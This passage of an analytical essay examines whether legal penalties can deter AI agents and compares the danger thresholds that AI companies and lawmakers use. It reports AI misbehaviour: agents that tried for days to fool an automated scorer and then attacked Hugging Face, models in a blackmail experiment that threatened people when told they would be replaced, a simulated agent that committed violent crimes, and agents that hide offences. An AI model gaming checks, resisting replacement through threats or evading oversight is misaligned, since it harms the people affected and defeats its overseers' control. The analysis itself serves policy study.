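Offenders are often unlikely to be punished. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites figures from New South Wales, where legal action begins within 90 days for about 30% of non-domestic assaults and 21% of thefts from a person. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) cites an estimate that a cyberattack in the United States has a 0.05% chance of leading to a prosecution, compared with 46% for a violent crime. At 0.05%, a penalty would have to be equivalent to a loss of more than €20 million to deter a €10,000 theft. Because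 human hackers are seldom prosecuted, an AI agent's lack of fear adds less danger in hacking than it would in crimes that police usually solve.

The threat of prison doesn't deter people who are ready to die, such as suicide attackers or Andreas Lubitz, the pilot who crashed his airliner in 2015. They may still drop a plan that looks likely to fail, so a locked door can discourage some of them. The human baseline therefore covers a wide range, and some of the most destructive people are the hardest to deter.

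Prison also prevents crime by incapacitation, which means removing an actor's ability to commit further acts. A burglar in a cell can't break into houses, even if he is neither sorry nor afraid. An AI agent can be much easier to incapacitate than a person, because an administrator can cancel its password in seconds. But this usually happens after the first offence and affects only the copies the administrator has found. Deterrence can prevent the first offence and can work on offenders nobody has identified.

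### What does an agent have to lose?

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI agents don't by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter them. Public disgrace may not matter to them either. Much of the harm they do also comes from incompetence. For example, a customer-service agent that gives a wrong answer about an unfamiliar case hasn't weighed the benefits of lying, so a threat wouldn't improve the answer.

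Developers might be able to build agents that do care about money or freedom, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent that wanted money would have a reason to cheat its employer, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, models that learned they would be replaced often responded with threats. This only weakly supports Kolt's warning, because the company in the scenario planned to replace the model however well it behaved.

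An agent may not need to value money for its own sake to be deterred. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that almost any goal requires resources, above all computing power. An agent that wants to design an app can't finish it if a court takes away its computers. If it understands this, it has a reason to avoid offences that carry this penalty, even if it feels nothing. Agents already respond to obstacles, for example by moving a slow job to faster machines.

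*'Hard AI crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) similarly separates deterrence from blame. Its example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. The agent may lack whatever would make blame appropriate, but the paper argues that the law can still deter it if the agent counts sanctions as losses. Suppose a manipulation would earn €1 million and carry an expected fine of €3 million. An agent designed to subtract expected fines from profits would not attempt it.

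It is easiest to imagine a fine deterring a program that has an explicit formula for profit, where the fine can be entered as a loss. An agent built on a language model has no obvious place to enter it. Arbel and colleagues say such an agent's goals come from its training data, the rewards it received in training, the instructions from its developer and user, and its situation. A developer can mention the fine in the instructions, but can't be sure how much weight the agent will give it.

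An agent that weighs the risk of a penalty can also reduce that risk by hiding what it does. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. This belief led hundreds of them to spend days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some of their exercises were impossible to solve honestly, which made cheating more attractive. A penalty will deter a calculating agent only if hiding the offence looks harder or less rewarding than not committing it.

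An agent might sometimes avoid punishment without hiding. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally". He expected it to find tricks too complicated for people to understand or notice. If people don't recognise an offence, they can't punish it, so the expected penalty would be zero.

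### Punishing agents in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested punishment directly in a simulated town with ten agents, all running on the same Grok model from xAI. The agents could talk, vote and work for pay. They could also punch or intimidate one another, steal and set fire to buildings. Violence and intimidation increased an agent's influence, which determined its pay.

In one study, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere in town, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. The researchers compared two ways of proving reports, with five runs of each. In the first, the chance of proof matched the share of such crimes that lead to legal action in New South Wales. In the second, a signed record of every action proved every report of a crime that had happened. The researchers specified in the agents' instructions which system applied.

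| | Proof as uncertain as in New South Wales | Proof from a signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports | 21 | 36 |
| Crimes by agents other than the main offender | 28 | 11 |

The sanctions did little to stop the agents that received them. Agents offended again after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight came in the last two hours of a run. The median time between a sanction and the agent's next offence was one game hour, which was about its next opportunity because each agent had one turn an hour. One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the sanctions. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

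The penalties were too weak to outweigh the gains from crime, so these results are weaker evidence than they appear that punishment doesn't deter AI agents. An act of intimidation, the most common crime, earned 80 points of influence, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. Only about a third of crimes led to a report, so the researchers roughly estimate that the expected penalty was 69 points with the signed record and 34 without it. A calculating offender in Becker's model would also have kept offending. Anchor received about one sanction for every four crimes, and that rate would have had to exceed 38% for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain from intimidation.

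However, Anchor may not have been calculating. Its profile included instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through "physical confrontations", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict, not as a drawback. In an earlier study in the same town, removing the effects of influence made no clear difference to the amount of crime. If Anchor was just following its instructions, a much heavier penalty might not have stopped it either.

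The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when proof was certain, as Nagin's finding about people would suggest. But the numbers are small, and the agents' instructions differed, with one version stating that a reported crime "is always proven" and the other only that it "may be proven". The firmer wording may have made the agents expect punishment, or they may have taken it as a hint about how to behave.

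The experiment has other major limitations. The researchers chose Grok because it had produced the most violent society in an earlier simulation, so other models may respond differently. Each run lasted only two simulated days, and one agent with an unusual profile dominated the results. The researchers were also testing their own product, since two of them designed the system that keeps the signed record and all three designed the rules that run on it. However, they registered their plans in advance and published their data. In *Law in Silico*, an earlier simulation they cite, agents committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment, but it tested only single decisions.

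Anchor is a better model of misuse than of misalignment, because somebody told it to cause trouble. A criminal can give an agent similar instructions, and punishing the agent wouldn't change what the criminal wants.

### When would a superintelligence obey the law?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers an AI with no regard for human welfare. It wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can choose whether to punish it.

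Suppose buying the zinc is worth 5 to the AI, an unpunished theft is worth 10, and a punished theft is worth −20. The AI will buy the zinc if it expects punishment. But people will punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with it. If they would lose 8 from the theft and 3 from punishing it, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 12 from punishing it, they will let the theft go, and the AI steals because it can work this out in advance.

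In the first case, the AI obeys the law because buying is the cheapest way to get zinc, so it doesn't need a conscience or a fear of prison. This result depends on the AI understanding the consequences and choosing whatever serves its goal best. It also depends on people always noticing a theft, knowing which AI did it, and being strong enough to punish the AI but not to prevent it from stealing.

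Perfect detection is the least realistic of these assumptions for today's agents. Suppose people catch the thief with probability q. The average value of stealing is then:

> (1 − q) × 10 − q × 20 = 10 − 30q

This is less than 5, the value of buying, only if q is greater than one in six. The chance of prosecution for a cyberattack is 0.05%, so the AI would steal.

Copies can also make deterrence harder by splitting a large theft into many small ones. If one agent steals €50, people will probably not pursue it, because doing so may cost more than the amount stolen. A million copies that each steal €50 take €50 million in total, but punishment becomes worthwhile only if people recognise the thefts as one operation and can punish it as a whole.

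The model's reassuring result also fails if an AI is too powerful to punish. Thompson considers other reasons it might hold back. People might escape to a rival AI that took less from them. If they couldn't escape, a patient AI might take only part of what they produced so that they would keep producing, while an impatient one would take everything at once. But this protects people only while they produce something the AI wants, and the AI would still take part of their output indefinitely, so it is a poor substitute for being able to punish the AI.

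An agent with only human-level abilities should be easier to punish, as long as it runs on computers that people control. The main difficulty is finding out what it did and which copies were involved.

### Which copy should pay?

Arbel and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user asks Claude to improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, others deny responsibility, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network.

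Shutting down the wrong copy of an AI agent might not harm anything the offending copy cares about. The article compares the copies to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty commits the crimes and Anna always gets the blame, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna might confess so that Betty can continue, and the law would have to punish both to deter them.

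The right target for a sanction therefore depends on the copies' goals. If a thousand copies share a goal, losing one is a small setback, so a sanction has to affect all of them. If each copy's only goal is to complete its own task, punishing the other 999 won't deter the offender. Copies with identical software may have different goals, and agents built on different models may share one.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the Algorithmic Corporation or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI agents would run. It could own money and computing power, sign contracts and appear in court as a defendant. Its actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate, and the AI in charge could give other agents limited permission to use the certificate.

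If the A-corp caused harm, a court could take some of its assets. The agents running it would need those assets for their own goals, so they would have something to lose. They would also have a reason to keep the certificate away from agents that might waste the money or break the law. An A-corp that gave out permissions carelessly would eventually run out of money for computing. The A-corps that survived would tend to have consistent goals, so a court could punish each one as a unit without working out which copy did what.

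This is a prediction, since A-corps don't exist yet. An agent might still empty an A-corp's accounts for one large gain before a court could act, as a human fraudster might. An agent that can steal computing power doesn't need an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal requirements, but the agents most in need of deterrence may be those that avoid registration. Kolt's warning applies too, because an agent with assets to protect may put them ahead of its client's interests.

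### Deterring the people behind the agent

Perhaps the law doesn't need to deter agents if it can deter the people who build and use them. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law proposes building agents with a mechanism that makes them take legal penalties into account. But it holds that only people can be punished, either for failing to include such a mechanism or for delegating carelessly.

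Abbott and Sarch take the alternative seriously but also prefer to hold people responsible. One of their examples is Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that gave a program $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and in 2015 the Swiss police seized the program along with its purchases. They later returned everything except the drugs.

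In that case, the police could easily find the artists. Cases are harder when an AI does something criminal and no identifiable person is guilty of a crime. Abbott and Sarch argue that there is a coherent legal case for convicting the AI, since courts already convict corporations. Punishment could include deactivating or reprogramming the AI, or imposing losses on the people and companies involved. It might deter others and express society's disapproval. But they conclude that punishing AI is "not justified", because modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with broader civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with less disruption.

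Deterring people makes most sense for misuse, because a customer who tells an agent to commit fraud can go to prison for it. But the customer no longer needs human accomplices. A gang leader has to find several people willing to risk prison, and any of them may refuse or go to the police. An agent may refuse too, but this depends on its training and safeguards.

Liability can also make companies more careful if victims can trace the harm to them. Suppose a firm's agents cause €3 million of damage to other people each year, and monitoring that costs €1 million would prevent half of it. If the firm has to pay for all the damage, monitoring would save it €1.5 million in compensation, which is more than the monitoring costs. If victims can trace only one incident in five, monitoring would save it just €300,000, which is less than the monitoring costs. As with the bank clerk, a high chance of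 being held responsible can matter more than a harsh law.

Even a good tracing system has limits. Arbel and colleagues note that an agent's owner may be dead, bankrupt, in another country or impossible to find, and that even a careful owner may be unable to predict or watch every decision. They compare punishing only the owner to punishing only Walmart when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. The employee knows what he is planning and can easily stop himself, so the law should give him a reason to.

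A company can test and monitor an agent far more closely than an employee, so the comparison overstates the owner's difficulty in that respect. This makes holding companies liable more effective, but liability helps little against someone who secretly runs a stolen or freely available model.

### Can training replace the fear of punishment?

Developers can also change an agent's behaviour without threatening it. In training, they reward some outputs and penalise others, which adjusts the model so that the penalised behaviour becomes less likely. This works even if the agent doesn't expect a penalty later, and the change carries over to every new copy.

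Training can have large effects, as when Anthropic taught its models the reasons for resisting temptation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite another example from replays of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. Newer Claude models began the attack in 0% to 13% of cases, compared with 83% for the model that originally carried it out.

But a model may learn a narrower lesson than its developers intended. Arbel and colleagues compare such a model to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is allowed. A model trained on examples of fraud may not recognise a new kind, even though a law against fraud would cover it.

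Ideally, an agent would obey the law because it accepts the law as a standard for its own conduct. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this attitude in people the "internal point of view". Kolt suggests that agents with this attitude might obey when nobody is watching and respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. He also calls this "a tall order", because agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a test without achieving its aim. It could be hard to tell an agent that had accepted the law from one that had only learned to pass the tests.

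People hold back from crime out of conscience as well as fear. Most clerks wouldn't steal a customer's money even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they think stealing is wrong. A reliably trained agent with no fear could be safer than a clerk who is honest only because he fears the auditors.

Training is less reliable than a conscience in another way, however, because someone else can undo it. A criminal can retrain a freely available model once to commit fraud, and every copy of the retrained model will lack both a conscience and a fear of prison. The law can then deter only the criminal.

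## Which danger thresholds are in use, and would others work better?

The human-equivalence threshold doesn't account for how many copies of an agent are running, how fast they work or whether they fear punishment. AI companies and lawmakers have written their own thresholds, and hardly any of them compare a model with a malicious person.

A company's threshold is usually part of what Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain ability, the developer must delay it until certain precautions are in place. The best-known examples are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Anterola, Ball and colleagues compared the three policies in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) and found that they differ in both what they measure and how strict they are.

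| Threshold | What crosses it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Uplift |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Replacing a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Equality with a human |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in important jobs | Wide access and heavy reliance, plus a moderate ability to act alone and deceive | Access and capability |
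| Anthropic, AI research | Replacing all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Equality with humans, or pace |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Meaningful help to novices in making a known threat | Uplift |
| OpenAI High, hacking | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Capability |
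| OpenAI Critical, hacking | Breaking into many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws, or inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack, without human help | Capability |
| OpenAI High, AI research | Helping as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Equality with a human |
| OpenAI Critical, AI research | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Better than a human, or pace |
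| Google DeepMind, biology and hacking | Enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift and expected harm |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Progress well above historical rates because of AI | Pace |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Size of the harm |

The Anthropic rows come from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* separates its two levels by whether a model could make existing routes to severe harm worse (High) or open new ones (Critical).

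### Where companies still compare models with people

When these policies compare a model with people, they specify which people. To reach OpenAI's High level for AI research, a model must help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. To cross the current threshold, a model must be able to replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. An agent as good as an entry-level researcher would have crossed the earlier threshold but would not cross the current one.

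Anthropic has moved its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons closer to a human comparison. Until May 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic had admitted in April that many models already met this wording if read literally, though the company didn't think they posed the danger it had in mind. The new wording describes a team that could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. A comparison with humans can therefore be clearer than a threshold based on how much a model helps, because almost any useful program gives an expert some help.

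Uplift thresholds also need a fixed baseline, so that developers don't compare each model only with the latest competing one. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

The policies differ most on hacking. Anthropic has had no threshold for it since rewriting its policy in February 2026. In April, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for hacking and introduced extra safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy.

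Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most hacking-related work, while vetted security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed its newest model in November to improve protection against unauthorised hacking. These precautions show that a company can be careful without a threshold, but outsiders then have no published standard to hold it to.

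### What happens when a model crosses one

OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical level for hacking. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests couldn't rule out that level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released GPT-6 Astra to the public with stronger protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking features.

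Crossing OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking therefore delayed the model's release somewhat and changed the conditions, but the public still got access. This may be reasonable if the protections work. It means that treating a model as "dangerous" under these policies is closer to setting conditions on its release than to banning it.

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in OpenAI's thresholds. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated only High, and the agents were running inside OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concluded that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now wants evidence of safety before training continues as well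 as before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this evidence would ideally be a structured argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, although the company doubts that such an argument can yet be as rigorous for AI.

Crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds now has weaker consequences than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. The company argues that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace of development.

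### Deaths and dollars in the law

California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the harm a model might contribute to, regardless of the model's skill. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident and meet a numerical threshold for severity, and only certain kinds of incident count. These include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and acts by an AI without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. The definition therefore still relies on a comparison with humans to determine which acts count.

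A billion dollars is a high threshold for a crime, but computer disasters can exceed it. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost about $10 billion. The criminal who used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations in 2025 demanded far less than $1 billion in total.

Numbers like these are easy to apply only after a disaster, because nobody can predict a death toll from a model's test results. SB 53 largely leaves developers to judge the risk in advance. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the law penalises a company for failing to follow its own safety policy rather than for missing a shared standard.

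### Measuring the pace of AI progress

Thresholds for AI research address a different danger. If AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, all the other risks may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. A model can cross OpenAI's Critical threshold by speeding up progress to five times the normal rate for several months, and Anthropic's by doubling the normal rate for a year. The two thresholds are close, since three months at five times the normal rate would bring 12 months of extra progress, the same as a year at double the rate.

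Anterola and colleagues propose the second version as a minimum for every company and test it on a combined index of AI benchmarks. Claude models gained about 16 points a year on the index between early 2024 and early 2025. From November 2025 to April 2026 they gained about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times as fast, so Mythos Preview didn't cross the proposed threshold.

This test takes few resources to run and doesn't require comparing AI with humans. But it measures an acceleration only after it has happened, and it can't show whether AI caused it or the company bought more computers. Anthropic has revised its version twice since February and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

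### How the expected-harm method works

For hacking and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues want thresholds to measure expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

> expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

They calculate this with AI and without it, and subtract the second result from the first. Then they adjust the difference for how the developer releases the model. A service that anyone can use counts as 1. A model that anyone can download counts as 2, because users can remove its safeguards and adapt it. A service for vetted customers counts as between 0.001 and 0.09, depending on how easily each type of attacker could pass the vetting.

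Suppose gangs in one country try to extort money from 1,000 firms a year. One attempt in 50 succeeds, and each success costs the victim €500,000 on average, so the expected harm is €10 million a year (1,000 × 0.02 × €500,000). The gangs then get an AI agent that is exactly as skilled as they are but cheap enough for them to make ten times as many attempts. The expected harm rises to €100 million a year, and AI has added €90 million of it.

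| Release | Multiplier | Harm added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | €180 million |
| Anyone can use it as a service | 1 | €90 million |
| Only vetted customers can use it | 0.01 | €0.9 million |

The agent is as good as a human criminal in every row, so the human-equivalence threshold can't distinguish between the rows. The agent doesn't have to be that good to increase the harm. If only one attempt in 200 succeeded, because the agent was clumsier than the gangs or because firms had learned to recognise its methods, the public service would still raise the total from €10 million to €25 million. If the attempts share a flaw, the average stays the same, but the harm may occur all at once.

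### What the method finds for hacking

Anterola and colleagues apply the method to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. One of their ten types of attack is a break-in at a large company followed by a ransom demand. They assume 5,000 extra attempts a year, a 60% chance of success and $4 million in damage per successful attack, which comes to $12 billion a year. Across all ten types, they estimate that releasing such a model as a publicly available service would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime.

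Nearly three quarters of this comes from phishing and other crimes that take little skill. The same calculation gives about $50 billion a year for a model that has never completed the simulated network. On these figures, most of the added harm would come from models much less capable than a skilled hacker, and a threshold set at that level would miss it.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their figures are weak. They chose the numbers for each type of attack so that the total without AI would be $500 billion, an estimate that could reasonably be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The large share from low-skill crime therefore results from their assumptions. They also leave out the help that AI gives to defenders, which they expect to be greatest against low-skill crime. If defenders cancelled out all of that crime, about $18 billion would remain.

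The 60% success rate is also doubtful. It comes from Mythos Preview's results on the simulated network, which had no active defenders. When the researchers instead multiplied estimated success rates for each stage of a similar attack, they got about 8%, which would cut the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They don't resolve the difference between the two estimates.

They are confident only that a public release would add more than $1 billion a year in damage, a figure they take from SB 53. The comparison is loose because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' use of the model to about 1.5% of what a public service would allow. Nobody has shown that vetting customers achieves this. Finding out would require data on fake identities, stolen accounts and evaded safeguards,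 and some of that data may not be public.

The method also rates a model that stays inside the company as almost harmless, which makes sense for misuse because few criminals could reach it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI, so an assessor who relied on this estimate would have underestimated the risk. Misalignment would need a separate calculation that replaces the number of criminals with the agent's own propensity to cause harm.

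### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that there is too little evidence to support a threshold. For hacking, they can check estimates against crime surveys, breach reports and tests on simulated networks. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no useful record of how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people die. Experts can estimate these numbers, but nobody can check the estimates against real attacks.

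Many existing tests cover planning and written knowledge, where models already do very well, but few cover the practical stages where most attempts would probably fail. This matters because the chances of success at each stage multiply. If planning has a 50% chance of success and the remaining stages together have a 1% chance, the whole attempt has a 0.5% chance. A model that made the planning perfect would raise the overall chance only to 1%. Large gains on written tests can therefore mean little extra danger, as laboratory trials with novices also suggest. That could change as automated laboratories take over more of the practical work.

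Admitting that a figure is unknown is more useful here than making one up, but a company still has to decide what to do with its next model. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definite evidence that it had reached that level, and Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4.

### The case for a human comparison as an early trigger

Karnofsky's tripwires are the best version of a threshold based on human ability, because a developer can define them before it has solid estimates of harm. It can picture an expert adviser, for example, and test whether a model can match one. A developer that waited for the estimates would start too late on some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft by a foreign state, which can take years to build.

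Karnofsky also avoids the rule's worst false alarms by considering how much damage an ability could do. He proposes a tripwire for an ability only if, without strong precautions, it would bring a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. Six abilities make his list, of which two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, and the others are mass persuasion and automated AI research. The test may leave out fraud, for example, because banks would probably respond to the first wave of AI fraud by spending more on detection before the losses became enormous.

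For each tripwire, Karnofsky suggests a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. One example tests whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Developers can run easier tests first, since a model that fails those would presumably fail the limit eval too. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test is left that could rule out the danger, so the developer should assume it is real.

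A threshold meant to give early warning can still be set too low. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had described, didn't justify those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation. A threshold is also of little use once every leading model has passed it, which is becoming a problem for thresholds based on written knowledge.

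### The case for looking at access and defences

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of the danger comes from an AI system's power, meaning how much it can change in the world, rather than from its capability. In their view, people largely decide how much power a system has when they choose where to use it and what it may do without permission. They mainly recommend resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm.

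One of their examples is phishing. A model asked to write a persuasive email to a company's customers can't distinguish a marketing department from a thief, because the text can be the same for both. An email filter that checks the sender and the link has a much better chance of stopping the theft. Unlike any capability threshold for the model, the filter also works against emails written by people or by models with no safeguards.

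The argument fits much of the evidence on harm so far. Hospitals that install security fixes promptly are safer from every intruder, human or not, and an agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it. The argument may also stay relevant longer than a test score, since good defences remain useful when the next model appears. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a related argument for helping defenders before strong hacking abilities become widely available. OpenAI sells such abilities, so it has an interest in stressing what others should do, but the paper also calls for security requirements on developers.

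Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to stay in control partly by limiting permissions and monitoring what systems do. This view is harder to defend for agents that gain access nobody gave them, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Better isolation might have contained those agents, so the incident doesn't refute the argument. But a developer can't judge what an agent could access without also judging how skilled it is.

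Resilience is also hard to turn into a threshold. A developer may know how its own staff use a model but has little idea how well 10,000 customers have secured their networks, and it has no control once people can download the model. Anthropic's row on misaligned AI comes closest to a workable version. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets, even if the systems are only moderately good at acting alone. A developer can check these conditions inside its own company.

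### One agent, different answers

A hypothetical agent breaks into small firms' networks about as well as an average professional tester. It completes the simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. It has never found a previously unknown flaw, it fails against well-defended targets, and it adds nothing in biology or AI research. Its developer offers it to the public as a service. If criminals used it for 300,000 extra attacks a year, 2% of them succeeded, and each success cost the victim $100,000, the agent would add 6,000 victims and $600 million in damage a year.

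| Threshold | Does the agent cross it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to an average professional | Yes | It matches one at this job |
| Equal to a top expert | No | It can't find new flaws |
| OpenAI High | Unclear | Small firms may not count as reasonably well defended |
| OpenAI Critical | No | It fails against well-defended targets |
| Anthropic | No | The policy has no hacking threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | "Severe scale" has no figure attached |
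| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No single attack comes near $1 billion |
| Karnofsky's damage test | No | The total is far below $10 billion |
| Expected harm above $1 billion a year | Not as a public service, but yes as a download | Doubling $600 million gives $1.2 billion |
| Access and defences | Depends on the user and the target | An agent limited to its owner's test server is safe enough; a clinic with old software is exposed |

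Part of the disagreement is about how much harm is acceptable. The laws and Karnofsky's tripwires are meant for catastrophes, and 6,000 burgled firms don't count as one in their sense. Someone who wants to prevent ordinary crime needs a much lower figure than a billion dollars, whichever method they use.

The methods would still differ in other ways even if everybody agreed on the figure. Only the expected-harm result changes when the developer lets people download the model. When clinics replace their old software, the result improves under the approach based on access and defences, but the expected-harm result stays the same unless somebody updates the success rate used to calculate it. The human comparison gives the same result in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how the developer should release the agent.

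### Easy tests and accurate ones

The thresholds that are easiest to test are the least direct measures of danger. A developer can run an agent on a simulated network ten times within days, often for a few thousand dollars, and an outside tester can repeat the test. A laboratory trial of uplift costs far more and takes so long that newer models have replaced the tested ones by the time it ends. An expected-harm estimate needs no laboratory, but it depends on numbers that nobody has measured well, so two honest analysts could easily differ by a factor of ten and reach opposite conclusions about the same release.

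A threshold needs to be more accurate when crossing it has more serious consequences. If crossing it only leads to further testing, a false alarm wastes a few weeks of work, and a crude comparison with a human professional may be good enough. If crossing it means withholding a useful model for a year, the developer and its customers can reasonably expect better evidence.

Anterola and colleagues use both kinds. For hacking, they propose extra safeguards once a model completes the simulated network at least once in a set number of attempts, with the same computing budget for every model, rather than once it reaches a dollar figure. They chose a yes-or-no test because no model before 2026 had completed the network, so the first success marked a change in ability, and because a particular success rate would be easier to dispute. Testers would have to fix the number of attempts in advance and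 report the uncertainty, since small samples are imprecise. For example, two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The harm estimate helps show which ways of releasing the model need the most scrutiny.

Under this proposal, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have triggered extra safeguards in April 2026. The hypothetical agent would trigger them too, although its estimated harm as a public service is below $1 billion. Independent testers could check today whether an agent meets the trigger, but no authority can yet enforce a common threshold on every company.
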